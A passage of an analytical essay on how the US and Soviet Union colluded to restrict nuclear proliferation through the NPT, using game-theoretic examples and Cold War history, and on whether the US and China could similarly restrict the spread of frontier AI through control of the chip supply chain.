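# Great-power collusion against the spread of a technology: the Cold War nuclear case and AI today

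## Background: the nuclear treaty, the two superpowers and the AI supply chain

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons against each other while working together to keep most other countries from building any. In the 1950s both began sharing civilian nuclear technology with their allies. Soon afterwards, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), they jointly created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. In the 1960s they negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* treats this cooperation as the historical basis of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons,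 and argues that renewed great-power rivalry is now weakening it.

The United States and China lead the field in advanced artificial intelligence and distrust each other, much as the two superpowers did. In 2026 they held summits while American export controls (government rules that forbid sales abroad or require a license for them) still restricted the chips China could buy. Whether they could work together to limit the spread of AI, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons, depends on what made that cooperation possible.

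### What collusion means

Collusion here means two rival great powers coordinating to stop other states from acquiring a capability that both powers keep for themselves. Those other states are called third states, and they include allies and neutrals as well as adversaries. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) applied the word to the superpowers and documented their collusion in negotiating and enforcing the NPT.

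Allies were central to the deal that made the treaty possible. In the early 1960s Washington was trying to set up a nuclear-armed NATO force, and Moscow feared any step that would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) traces how the two governments settled the matter between themselves from 1964 to 1966. Neither superpower gave up any warheads under the deal, which kept the existing arrangements in Europe and denied West Germany, an American ally, an independent nuclear capability.

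Collusion differs from arms control as most people now use that term. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of the field, defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for, which would include collusion. But McDonnell notes that common usage has narrowed, and here the term means limits that rivals accept on themselves. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their own intermediate-range missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a case for this kind of restraint in AI, holding that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A pact on those lines could bind only those two countries. Some schemes, such as *An International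 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combine arms control with collusion by halting the two leaders and all other states together.

A great power can also hold back third states without its rival's help. Adam Scheinman (2021) credits American diplomatic pressure with ending undeclared nuclear programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s. Both governments relied on the United States for their security, so Washington hardly needed Moscow's help. Collusion becomes necessary when a state can turn to the rival power for technology or protection.

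Under universal cooperation, no one would have a privilege to protect. The nearest nuclear example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal that nations hand over the technology to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, reports as one explanation that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), two decades later, required much less of the superpowers.

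### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It now has 191 parties. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Because of the cutoff date, no other country can qualify, even if it builds nuclear weapons. The list of parties in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) shows that China and France joined only in 1992, so only three of the five were parties for the treaty's first two decades.

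The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, sets different duties for each category of state. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state get them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive them, make them or seek help in making them. In return, all parties keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and agree to share equipment, materials and information for it. Article VI also commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

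The treaty's inspections cover nuclear material, not missiles or bomb designs as such. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept IAEA safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in its peaceful nuclear activities, so that inspectors can tell whether it has diverted any to weapons. The treaty requires nothing comparable of the five nuclear-weapon states. It also bars all parties from supplying such material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

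A state may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. The treaty sets no penalty for cheating, leaving or staying out, so enforcement has always depended on governments able and willing to impose their own.

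Scholars disagree about why so many countries accepted such unequal terms. One explanation, known as the grand bargain, is that states joined voluntarily in return for civilian technology, disarmament pledges and the assurance that their neighbours would also forgo nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) argues that nobody could force states without nuclear weapons to renounce them, so the rules had to serve those states' core interests.

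On the cartel view, the nuclear-armed states imposed the treaty to protect their own privilege. Other countries complied because refusing would have left them worse off, and the promises of technology and disarmament mainly made the treaty easier to accept.

The treaty's text fits both views. The sharing of civilian technology and the disarmament pledge look like one side of a trade, but the closed list of nuclear-weapon states looks like a cartel's membership rule, as does Article VIII, which lets any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty block an amendment. Coe and Vaynman think both views are needed, since the superpowers had to work together to coerce some states but could do so only because most complied voluntarily. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* gives a similar account, in which the superpowers mix threats and bribes: some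 states join on the treaty's own terms, others want extra benefits, and a few face punishment.

The arrangement is under strain. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the treaty's five-yearly review failed to reach agreement for the third time in a row. The American delegate blamed Iran. In a complaint that largely matches the cartel view, Iran's delegate replied that the United States, Britain and France were themselves violating the treaty by refusing to eliminate their arsenals.

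### What a bomb takes, and what a frontier model takes

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), a working design and a means of delivery. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope a weapon needs, and raising that share takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium takes a reactor to produce it and a chemical plant to separate it from spent fuel. Both routes require large, specialised facilities, and producing the material is usually the hardest part of the project, which is why the treaty's inspectors track material above all. A design is knowledge, and the basic physics has been public for decades. Delivery requires aircraft or missiles and often comes late, which gives other governments time to act. In Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of scholarly reviews, the historian Hal Brands points out that a state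 may need several years after its first successful test before it can deliver a weapon in wartime.

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, has a longer list of inputs: specialised chips, electricity, data, skilled people, algorithms and the money to pay for them. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through the chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The computing power used for training, or compute, has grown very quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2, and considers another ten-thousandfold increase possible by 2030. A single training run on that scale would use tens of millions of H100-class chips (the H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip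 when GPT-4 came out), draw 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, and require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Those figures make chips look like the fissile material of AI, and Hatz finds that several of the proposals she reviews treat them that way. The parallel depends on Belfield's explicit assumption that more compute keeps producing better models. Better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many sites, would weaken the parallel. The other inputs are unlike uranium because algorithms spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and data is easy to copy.

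The output differs even more, because a finished model is a file. Every additional bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a second copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing and can run on far fewer chips than the developer needed for training. One way models spread is theft. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels that the research organisation RAND had defined, the level at which a company can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Models also spread when developers deliberately release the weights for anyone to download. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts the 1940s, when governments kept their bomb scientists in isolation, with today, when private companies lead AI research and much recent progress has come from models they released openly.

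Abstaining from AI would also mean giving up more than abstaining from nuclear weapons did. Under the NPT, a country could give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same model may help plan a cyberattack and write a bank's software. This makes it much harder to offer countries the civilian uses without the military ones.

### The chip supply chain

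Of the inputs to AI, chips most resemble fissile material, and no country makes advanced AI chips alone. The process begins with design in the United States, where Nvidia is the leading designer, ahead of AMD, Google and Amazon. These companies use specialised software to lay out circuits, and MacroPolo, a think tank's archive, lists two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, as the critical suppliers of that software.

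To print those circuits on silicon, a factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML took in $27.5 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The same ranking puts Japan's Tokyo Electron among the top five toolmakers, alongside the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Japan matters at least as much for materials. Shin-Etsu leads in silicon wafers, and JSR is a major producer of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which the lithography machine prints its pattern.

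Most fabrication happens in Taiwan. TrendForce estimates that TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, held a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. South Korea's SK Hynix leads the market for this memory, followed by Samsung and the American firm Micron. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging.

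A shortage at any of these stages limits the final output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck, and in the second half of 2025 the four American designers used nearly the entire world supply. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

The finished chips go into data centres, where operators connect thousands of them and supply power and cooling. Amazon, long the largest seller of cloud computing, is the leading operator, followed closely by Microsoft and Google.

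In Belfield's comparison, each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporters' club for nuclear technology, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. By that measure, the AI chain is easier to police. But every leading firm in it is American or based in a country or territory that depends on American security support. None is Chinese, whereas the Soviet Union in 1968 made its own fissile material.

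### Six conditions

The nuclear case suggests six conditions for collusion to work:

- A shared interest: both great powers expect to lose more than they gain if third states acquire the technology.
- Control over allies: each can make its own allies and clients comply at a bearable cost.
- Control over the key technology: the two can deny third states an input that nobody can do without.
- Slow diffusion: knowledge and finished products spread slowly enough for denial to matter.
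- Detectable programmes: a forbidden effort shows itself while there is still time to stop it.
- Acceptance of each other's possession: neither power is still trying to take the capability away from the other.

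## Why rivals would enforce together, and what that requires

To stop an ally from building a bomb, a patron has to threaten it with the loss of aid or protection, or offer more of both, and the quarrel may outlast the weapons programme. Yet the benefit goes to every state that would have feared the new arsenal, including the patron's chief rival. This mismatch between who bears the burden and who benefits is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory, a game-theoretic model of what each government would do, given what it expects the others to do.

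### The argument step by step

On their account, most governments would rather go without nuclear weapons, provided their neighbours do too, than live in a world full of nuclear states. They will hold back if they trust others to do the same. A few governments want the bomb regardless, and they can spoil the arrangement because a state gains little from restraint if its neighbour arms. Governments abstain when they believe the great powers will stop a neighbour that does not, and Hal Brands, a reviewer in Maddux's forum, regards this expectation as crucial.

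Someone therefore has to deal with the spoilers, and during the Cold War the superpowers had the best means of doing so. Neither had a good reason to act alone, because it would have carried the whole burden while its rival shared the benefit. The rival could also have taken advantage. If Washington had forced its allies to stay non-nuclear while Moscow armed a client or two, the Western camp would have ended up weaker, and an ally that resented American pressure could have turned to Moscow.

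Collusion addresses both problems. Each superpower polices its own side, which divides the work of enforcement, and refuses to help hold-outs on the other side, which removes the opportunity for exploitation. Coe and Vaynman prefer "collusion" to "cooperation" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and imposed its burdens on certain other states.

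Even two superpowers can sustain this only if they have few states to coerce. Voluntary compliance keeps the number of spoilers small enough to police, and policing them gives everyone else a reason to comply. Such an arrangement could appear stable for decades and then collapse quickly, since each state that breaks out makes enforcement harder and weakens the others' reasons to abstain. Its effect is also hard to measure. Counting only the programmes that superpower pressure visibly ended leaves out the governments that never started one because they expected that pressure to stop their neighbours. This may partly explain why Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation when earlier studies had not.

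The superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but Coe and Vaynman argue that they held back because each still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. France then quarrelled with Washington inside NATO, and China quarrelled with Moscow. Dealing with "newly nuclear—and newly obstreperous—allies" made both superpowers take more seriously the trouble an armed ally causes its own patron. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, asks how earlier cooperation fits this chronology, since the superpowers helped create the IAEA in the 1950s and concluded a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. A plausible answer is that neither step required much coercion of allies, which is the hard part of enforcement.

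### The evidence for collusion

Besides archival documents, Coe and Vaynman use a data set of the superpowers' reactions when a state failed to join the NPT or failed to comply with it. These cases can help distinguish collusion from ordinary rivalry, because ordinary rivals would excuse their own friends and court each other's hold-outs, whereas colluding rivals would press their own friends and refuse to support the other side's hold-outs. Coe and Vaynman find that the reactions support their predictions. Even Leopoldo Nuti, the sharpest critic of the theory in Maddux's forum, accepts that they supply abundant evidence of collusion. The superpowers coordinated when a third state's nuclear activity looked suspicious, pressed non-nuclear states to accept the treaty, and did not offer "assistance, reassurance, or any support" to states seeking the bomb.

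Private dealings are harder to trace, and the case for collusion is better documented for Washington than for Moscow. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, a history of American and Canadian policy after India's first nuclear test in 1974, recounts that Henry Kissinger had secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify the NPT. Washington had sponsored the treaty, but Kissinger wanted to keep China unsure about Japan's nuclear intentions. He changed the advice only after the Indian test. Moscow may have given its own friends similar advice, but historians would have more trouble finding out. In a review essay for *Forum, No. 8* (2015), by Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, Vaynman notes that a recent set of histories of the treaty says little about the Soviet side, and supposes that Soviet records are much less accessible.

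### A worked example

Small numbers make the logic easier to check. The figures below are invented for illustration and do not come from Coe and Vaynman's model.

In this simple model, each superpower has one ally that may build a bomb. If the ally does, its patron's payoff falls by 4, because an armed ally can drag the patron into crises. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, cites Israel in 1973 as a case in which an American president had to step in to prevent dangerous nuclear signalling or use. The other superpower's payoff falls by 6, because it faces another hostile arsenal. Coercing its own ally lowers a superpower's payoff by 5 and is assumed, for now, always to work.

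If neither superpower acts, both allies arm and each superpower loses 4 + 6 = 10. The table shows each superpower's gain relative to that outcome, which counts as zero.

| | Soviet Union coerces its ally | Soviet Union does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **United States coerces its ally** | US +5, USSR +5 | US −1, USSR +6 |
| **United States does nothing** | US +6, USSR −1 | US 0, USSR 0 |

When both coerce their allies, each avoids the loss of 10 and gives up 5. When only Washington does, it avoids a loss of 4 and gives up 5, so it ends up 1 worse off, while Moscow avoids a loss of 6 and gives up nothing. Whatever Moscow does, Washington does better by 1 if it leaves its ally alone (6 instead of 5, or 0 instead of −1). Moscow faces the same choice. Both therefore do nothing and get 0, although both could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

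The result depends on how much a superpower loses by coercing its ally, which represents its control over that ally. If the loss is below 4, each superpower coerces its own ally even if its rival does nothing, because it avoids a greater loss by doing so. If the loss is above 10, coercion isn't worthwhile even if both take part. Collusion makes a difference only between 4 and 10, where neither would act alone but both gain by acting together.

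The losses from an armed ally represent the shared interest. Suppose each patron sees its own ally's bomb as an advantage worth 3, roughly as the superpowers saw some of their clients' bombs in the 1950s. If both coerce their allies, each avoids the loss of 6 from the rival's ally but gives up the advantage of 3 and loses 5 by coercing. The net result is −2, so no bargain is possible. If each patron instead sees its ally's bomb as a loss of 4 and nothing else changes, the same bargain is worth 5 to each side. Coe and Vaynman describe a change of this kind in the 1960s.

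Enforcement needs voluntary compliance because each additional ally is harder to coerce. Suppose each superpower has several allies determined to arm. Coercing the first takes 5 units of effort, and the next three take 7, 9 and 11, because money and credible threats run short. If both superpowers coerce one ally per round, each has a net gain of 5 from the first round, 3 from the second and 1 from the third. Each would lose 1 in a fourth round, so they stop after three. If each side has only three determined allies, none of them gets the bomb. If each side has ten, seven on each side get it, and governments that abstained only because their neighbours had abstained begin to reconsider.

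If coercion succeeds only with probability *s*, and the superpower loses the 5 whether or not it succeeds, each side gains an average of 10*s* − 5 from joint enforcement. That is 3 at *s* = 0.8 and 0 at *s* = 0.5. Two of the six conditions affect *s*. It rises with control over the key technology, because a patron will usually succeed if it controls an input its ally cannot get elsewhere. It falls as knowledge and finished products spread, because a threat to cut off supplies has little effect on a state that already has what it needs.

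### Keeping the bargain

If the superpowers dealt with each other only once, each would cheat. But because they deal with each other year after year, the prospect of losing the bargain can keep both from cheating. Suppose that once one side catches the other failing to coerce its ally, the deal ends for good and both get 0 from then on. Let *p* be the chance of noticing such cheating in any one period. Let *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with the present one.

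With coercion that always works, a government that keeps the bargain gets 5 every period, which adds up to 5/(1 − *δ*). A government that cheats gets 6 every period until its rival notices, which adds up to 6/(1 − *δ*(1 − *p*)). Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + 5*p*).

The table gives the smallest *δ* at which the rivals keep to the deal. In the two right-hand columns, coercion sometimes fails, which makes the deal less valuable and cheating more tempting.

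| Chance of noticing cheating per period | Coercion always works | Works 80% of the time | Works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

Even a short-sighted government keeps its word if cheating is always detected, but if the chance of detection is one in a hundred, it must care about the next period almost as much as the present one. The variable *p* therefore stands for detectable programmes. The columns also show that the conditions interact, since weaker control over supply requires better detection. In practice the problem is probably worse than the table suggests. If a patron can honestly try to coerce an ally and fail, the ally's bomb no longer proves that the patron cheated, and the rival has to judge how hard the patron tried.

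Whether rivals accept each other's possession of the technology matters partly because it affects *δ*. A government that hopes to strip its rival of the capability within a few years has little reason to value a bargain that pays off over decades. Hostility also changes what the bargain is worth. If each government counts half of its rival's gain as its own loss, and half of its rival's loss as its own gain, the required *δ* rises from 0.17 to 0.62 when detection is certain, and from 0.67 to 0.94 when the chance of detection is one in ten. Rivals can therefore collude without liking each other, but an active attempt to weaken the other side leaves little room for *δ* to meet the requirement.

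### Strategic parity and the German question

In Maddux's forum, Nuti thinks that Coe and Vaynman have misidentified what brought the superpowers together. Nuti accepts that the quarrels with France and China may have had some influence, but gives more weight to strategic parity. The Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in nuclear strength, and each could now devastate the other. While American territory was safe from a Soviet strike, sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies was a tolerable way to strengthen the alliance. Once it was no longer safe, an ally with access to those weapons could draw the United States into a war it might not survive. The Berlin and Cuban crises made this danger clear. Both governments then wanted to stabilise Europe, which for Moscow meant above all keeping the bomb from West Germany. Nuti sees non-proliferation partly as a by-product of this settlement.

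Much of the objection is consistent with the example. Parity makes an armed ally worse for its patron, and Soviet fear of West Germany makes one worse for the rival. Nuti explains why these effects changed, and Coe and Vaynman explain how two rivals would respond. Nuti seems more convincing on the causes of the change, at least for Moscow. He quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who described the treaty as "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, and who thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

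As that remark suggests, the superpowers sometimes put other interests ahead of non-proliferation, which the theory has more trouble explaining. When India tested in May 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. The West German parliament had by then approved the NPT, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. Washington showed similar flexibility towards Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, but "we will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti concludes that both superpowers treated non-proliferation as a luxury, to be pursued only when nothing more urgent was at stake.

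One possible explanation for the exceptions is that a nuclear-armed third state harms the great powers more in some cases than in others, and that India's bomb did Moscow little harm. But this weakens the theory, which can fit almost any record if the harm is allowed to vary freely. Coe and Vaynman's data are stronger evidence for a general tendency than a few exceptions are against it. The exceptions still matter to anyone planning a similar arrangement, because two powers that agree to stop one country may not agree to stop the next.

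### Threats mixed with bribes

Verdier approaches the same treaty from the side of the states that had to give something up. In Verdier's model these states come in pairs of local rivals, each of which would like to be the only one with a bomb and fears being the only one without. Let *z* measure the intensity of the rivalry and *c* the cost of building a bomb. A state that arms alone gets *z* − *c* and its unarmed neighbour gets −*z*. If both arm, each simply loses *c*. The superpowers offer a payment *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. Leaving aside the temptation to join and then cheat, for which the model has a separate penalty, a state joins when

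*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*,

that is, when payment and penalty together at least match what it would gain by arming alone.

Where the rivalry was mild, the treaty's standard terms were enough, and Verdier notes that countries such as Mexico, Peru and Senegal ratified quickly. States with more at stake, such as South Korea and Taiwan, needed security guarantees or specific threats. For a few, such as India and Pakistan, neither was enough. Tailoring the terms let the superpowers concede less than they would have with a single offer generous enough for the hardest cases, which would have given every other state more than was needed to win its agreement.

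Verdier's theory mostly complements Coe and Vaynman's. Verdier describes the tools of enforcement in more detail than their central argument does, but assumes that rivals enforce together, which is what Coe and Vaynman set out to explain. Verdier's model treats the nuclear powers as a single player and leaves out their dealings with each other. In terms of the worked example, Verdier starts in the cell where both superpowers already coerce and asks how they should spend their effort.

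Accounts differ over how much the offer of civilian nuclear technology encouraged states to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In her essay for the forum of Gavin and colleagues, Vaynman draws on Dane Swango's work to argue that it was a weak inducement. The technology appealed mainly to countries without a nuclear industry, which were not the ones that worried Washington. The United States could also supply states outside the treaty, so a government did not have to join to benefit.

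Threatening to withhold the same technology worked better. After India's test, according to *The Smiling Buddha effect*, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from states that had not ratified the NPT. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified within about two years. This supports Verdier's view that penalties are useful, but it complicates the distinction that Coe and Vaynman draw between coerced and voluntary compliance. A government that ratifies to keep its reactors supplied is not acting entirely voluntarily, although pressing it is far easier than a confrontation would be. If many of the treaty's seemingly willing members were in this position, how easy the treaty was to enforce depended on control over supply as well as on what those states wanted for themselves.

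### One superpower instead of two

The hardest episode for the theory came after the Soviet collapse. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it. At the 1995 conference, the United States secured an indefinite, unconditional extension, although most states wanted to tie it to progress on disarmament. In *A subtle call to greatness*, Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) point out that the two superpowers together had failed to obtain this in the original negotiations. They reject the common view that a world with two superpowers is the best setting for enforcement.

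Craig and colleagues base their argument on the options available to other states. During the Cold War, a state under pressure from one superpower could seek protection from the other or threaten to change sides. Superpowers also put less pressure on useful partners. Argentina, Brazil, Israel and South Africa all kept good or at least workable relations with Washington for long periods despite suspicions about their nuclear programmes. After 1991, a state under American pressure had no rival patron to turn to. The United States also had a stronger motive to stop proliferation, they argue, because nuclear weapons in the hands of its adversaries were the main obstacle to its dominance.

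The cases of South Korea and Taiwan showed that even during the Cold War, one power could do a good deal by itself to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Bell (2023) also credits American policy with coercing or persuading West Germany and Sweden to give up their nuclear programmes, and American sanctions with deterring other states from starting one. Bell lists collaboration with the Soviet Union as only one of several American measures against proliferation.

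The worked example suggests why a sole superpower might not need a partner. Without the Soviet Union, Washington can pressure the former Soviet client directly. If doing so means a loss of 5 but prevents a loss of 6, it is worthwhile without anyone's agreement. Coercing its own ally becomes worthwhile once the loss from doing so falls below 4, which is likely when the ally has nowhere else to go. So 1995 is good evidence that a sole superpower can manage without a partner, but much weaker evidence that one of two superpowers could. When there is a second patron, the escape routes that Craig and colleagues describe are open, and the superpowers can collude to close them.

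The United States also had more success extending the NPT in 1995 than stopping states determined to build a bomb. Most of the world had already joined the treaty by then, and Washington was entrenching rules it had built with Moscow's help. But India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and went on to build its own, all while the United States had no equal. Verdier adds that the loss of Soviet protection in the late 1980s and early 1990s spurred the nuclear programmes of North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The end of Soviet patronage gave the United States more leverage, but it also gave some former Soviet clients a new reason to want the bomb.

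Julia Macdonald, also writing in Maddux's forum, notes that enforcement has become increasingly burdensome for one superpower, and asks whether China would share the Soviet Union's desire to collude. With AI, the United States cannot count on the position it held in 1995, because a country it pressed to hold back could turn to China for models, chips or protection.

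## A shared interest in holding back third states

Collusion makes sense only if both great powers lose when a third state acquires the technology, and lose more than either could gain by arming or supplying a friend. The second condition is harder to meet, because a government can dislike the spread of a weapon in general and still make an exception for an ally it wants to strengthen or a paying customer.

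In 1961 the Kennedy administration debated making an exception for India. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), a study of declassified American records, describes a proposal by George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning. China was working towards a bomb, and McGhee wanted to encourage India, perhaps with American help, to test one first, so that a non-communist country would win the prestige. Secretary of State Dean Rusk vetoed even letting a White House adviser sound out the chairman of India's atomic energy commission. Rusk feared "a jungle path from which I see no exit", because an Indian bomb might lead to others.

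### The years of supply

In the 1950s both superpowers reasoned more like McGhee. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a program through which the United States offered other countries research reactors, fuel and training. The Soviet Union made similar offers to its allies. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) notes that the two countries also competed to sell nuclear power technology to the developing world. *Major New Publication* (National Security Archive, 2019) highlights a 1955 warning by a US Atomic Energy Commission official that Atoms for Peace could itself threaten peace.

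Moscow went furthest in its nuclear aid to China, helping to plan a plutonium complex and promising a sample atomic bomb. Cooperation began to break down in June 1959, and Moscow ended its help without delivering the bomb or any key component of the complex. But its civilian aid still had some military value. According to Burr and Richelson, an institute near Beijing that housed a Soviet-supplied research reactor later produced ten tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound China's enrichment plant needed. Similarly, India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

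The United States was meanwhile sharing some of its weapons technology with NATO. Nuti, in Maddux's forum, traces this sharing to the crises of 1956–57, which nearly broke the alliance. One aim was to keep the Europeans from building a fully independent force, but the sharing increased their interest in nuclear weapons. A congressional committee that inspected American bases in Europe in 1960 found that American control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak.

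France tested its first bomb in February 1960 and China in October 1964. A patron's strongest hold on an ally is protection, and an ally with its own deterrent needs less of it. France pulled out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966. China challenged Moscow for leadership of the communist world, and Chinese and Soviet troops fought along their border in 1969. A National Security Archive collection shows that Moscow was by then worried about China's nuclear potential, and that some American officials speculated that the Soviets might attack Chinese nuclear facilities.

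These quarrels started for reasons other than the bombs. Soviet aid to China collapsed five years before the Chinese test, and France's disputes with Washington also had other causes. But a bomb made a quarrelling ally much harder to bring back into line, and neither superpower had given that loss of control much weight when it was supplying reactors.

### The approach to Moscow in 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union did not collude to stop the Chinese bomb, which suggests that danger alone is not enough to produce collusion. President Kennedy thought that a nuclear China would upset world politics intolerably, and China had become Moscow's rival as well as Washington's. In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban was to halt or delay China's programme. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, suggested winning Soviet support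 through an understanding that covered West Germany as well as China, because the Soviets dreaded a nuclear-armed West Germany. He thought the superpowers could then compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

In April the American Joint Chiefs of Staff studied the options, which included sabotage, blockade, air attack and even a tactical nuclear weapon. They considered open force unrealistic for the United States alone. They thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China escalated or quickly gave in, but doubted that Moscow would be interested.

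In May 1963, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed a private exchange on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin would not discuss China and instead complained about the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO missile fleet that would give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, concluded that Moscow would never act against China unless Washington dropped the fleet or changed it substantially. His own plan would begin with political persuasion and end with joint American and Soviet air strikes.

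American officials kept seeking Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear program. Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry about a White House meeting on 21 June, at which William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that with Soviet help the Chinese "could be handled even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Kennedy was willing to consider trading away the MLF, but Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

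In July, Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow to conclude the test ban and to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev would not take up the subject. He said that a bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without one shouted the loudest, and that he could not isolate Beijing while France refused to join the test ban.

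Historians disagree about how much weight to put on the episode. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as talk without serious intent, but Burr and Richelson show that the planning went further. The Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack in December 1963, and American officials explored commando raids with the government on Taiwan. Nobody carried out the attack or the raids, and China tested its bomb unhindered.

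Khrushchev had already stopped helping China build a bomb, so his answer does not prove that he was indifferent to China getting one. Burr and Richelson offer a better explanation. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, and Khrushchev could hardly plot with Washington against a fellow communist state. He may well have preferred a China without the bomb, but joining the Americans to prevent it would have damaged his standing among the communist parties he claimed to lead.

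The United States also had a weaker interest in stopping China's bomb than Kennedy believed. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to an American attack than the United States would be to a Chinese one. China's bomb alarmed both superpowers, but at different times. By 1969 Moscow had come to fear China's arsenal, while Washington was taking its first steps towards a rapprochement with Beijing.

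### West Germany and the compromise of 1966

West Germany was a better target because both governments already opposed a German bomb and disagreed mainly about how to prevent one. Bundy had told Dobrynin that the MLF, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, would tie West Germany closer to the alliance and restrain any nationalist ambitions. Moscow thought the fleet would bring West Germany closer to control of nuclear weapons. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, raised the matter again that autumn, Rusk retorted that Moscow "had lost its virginity" by helping China.

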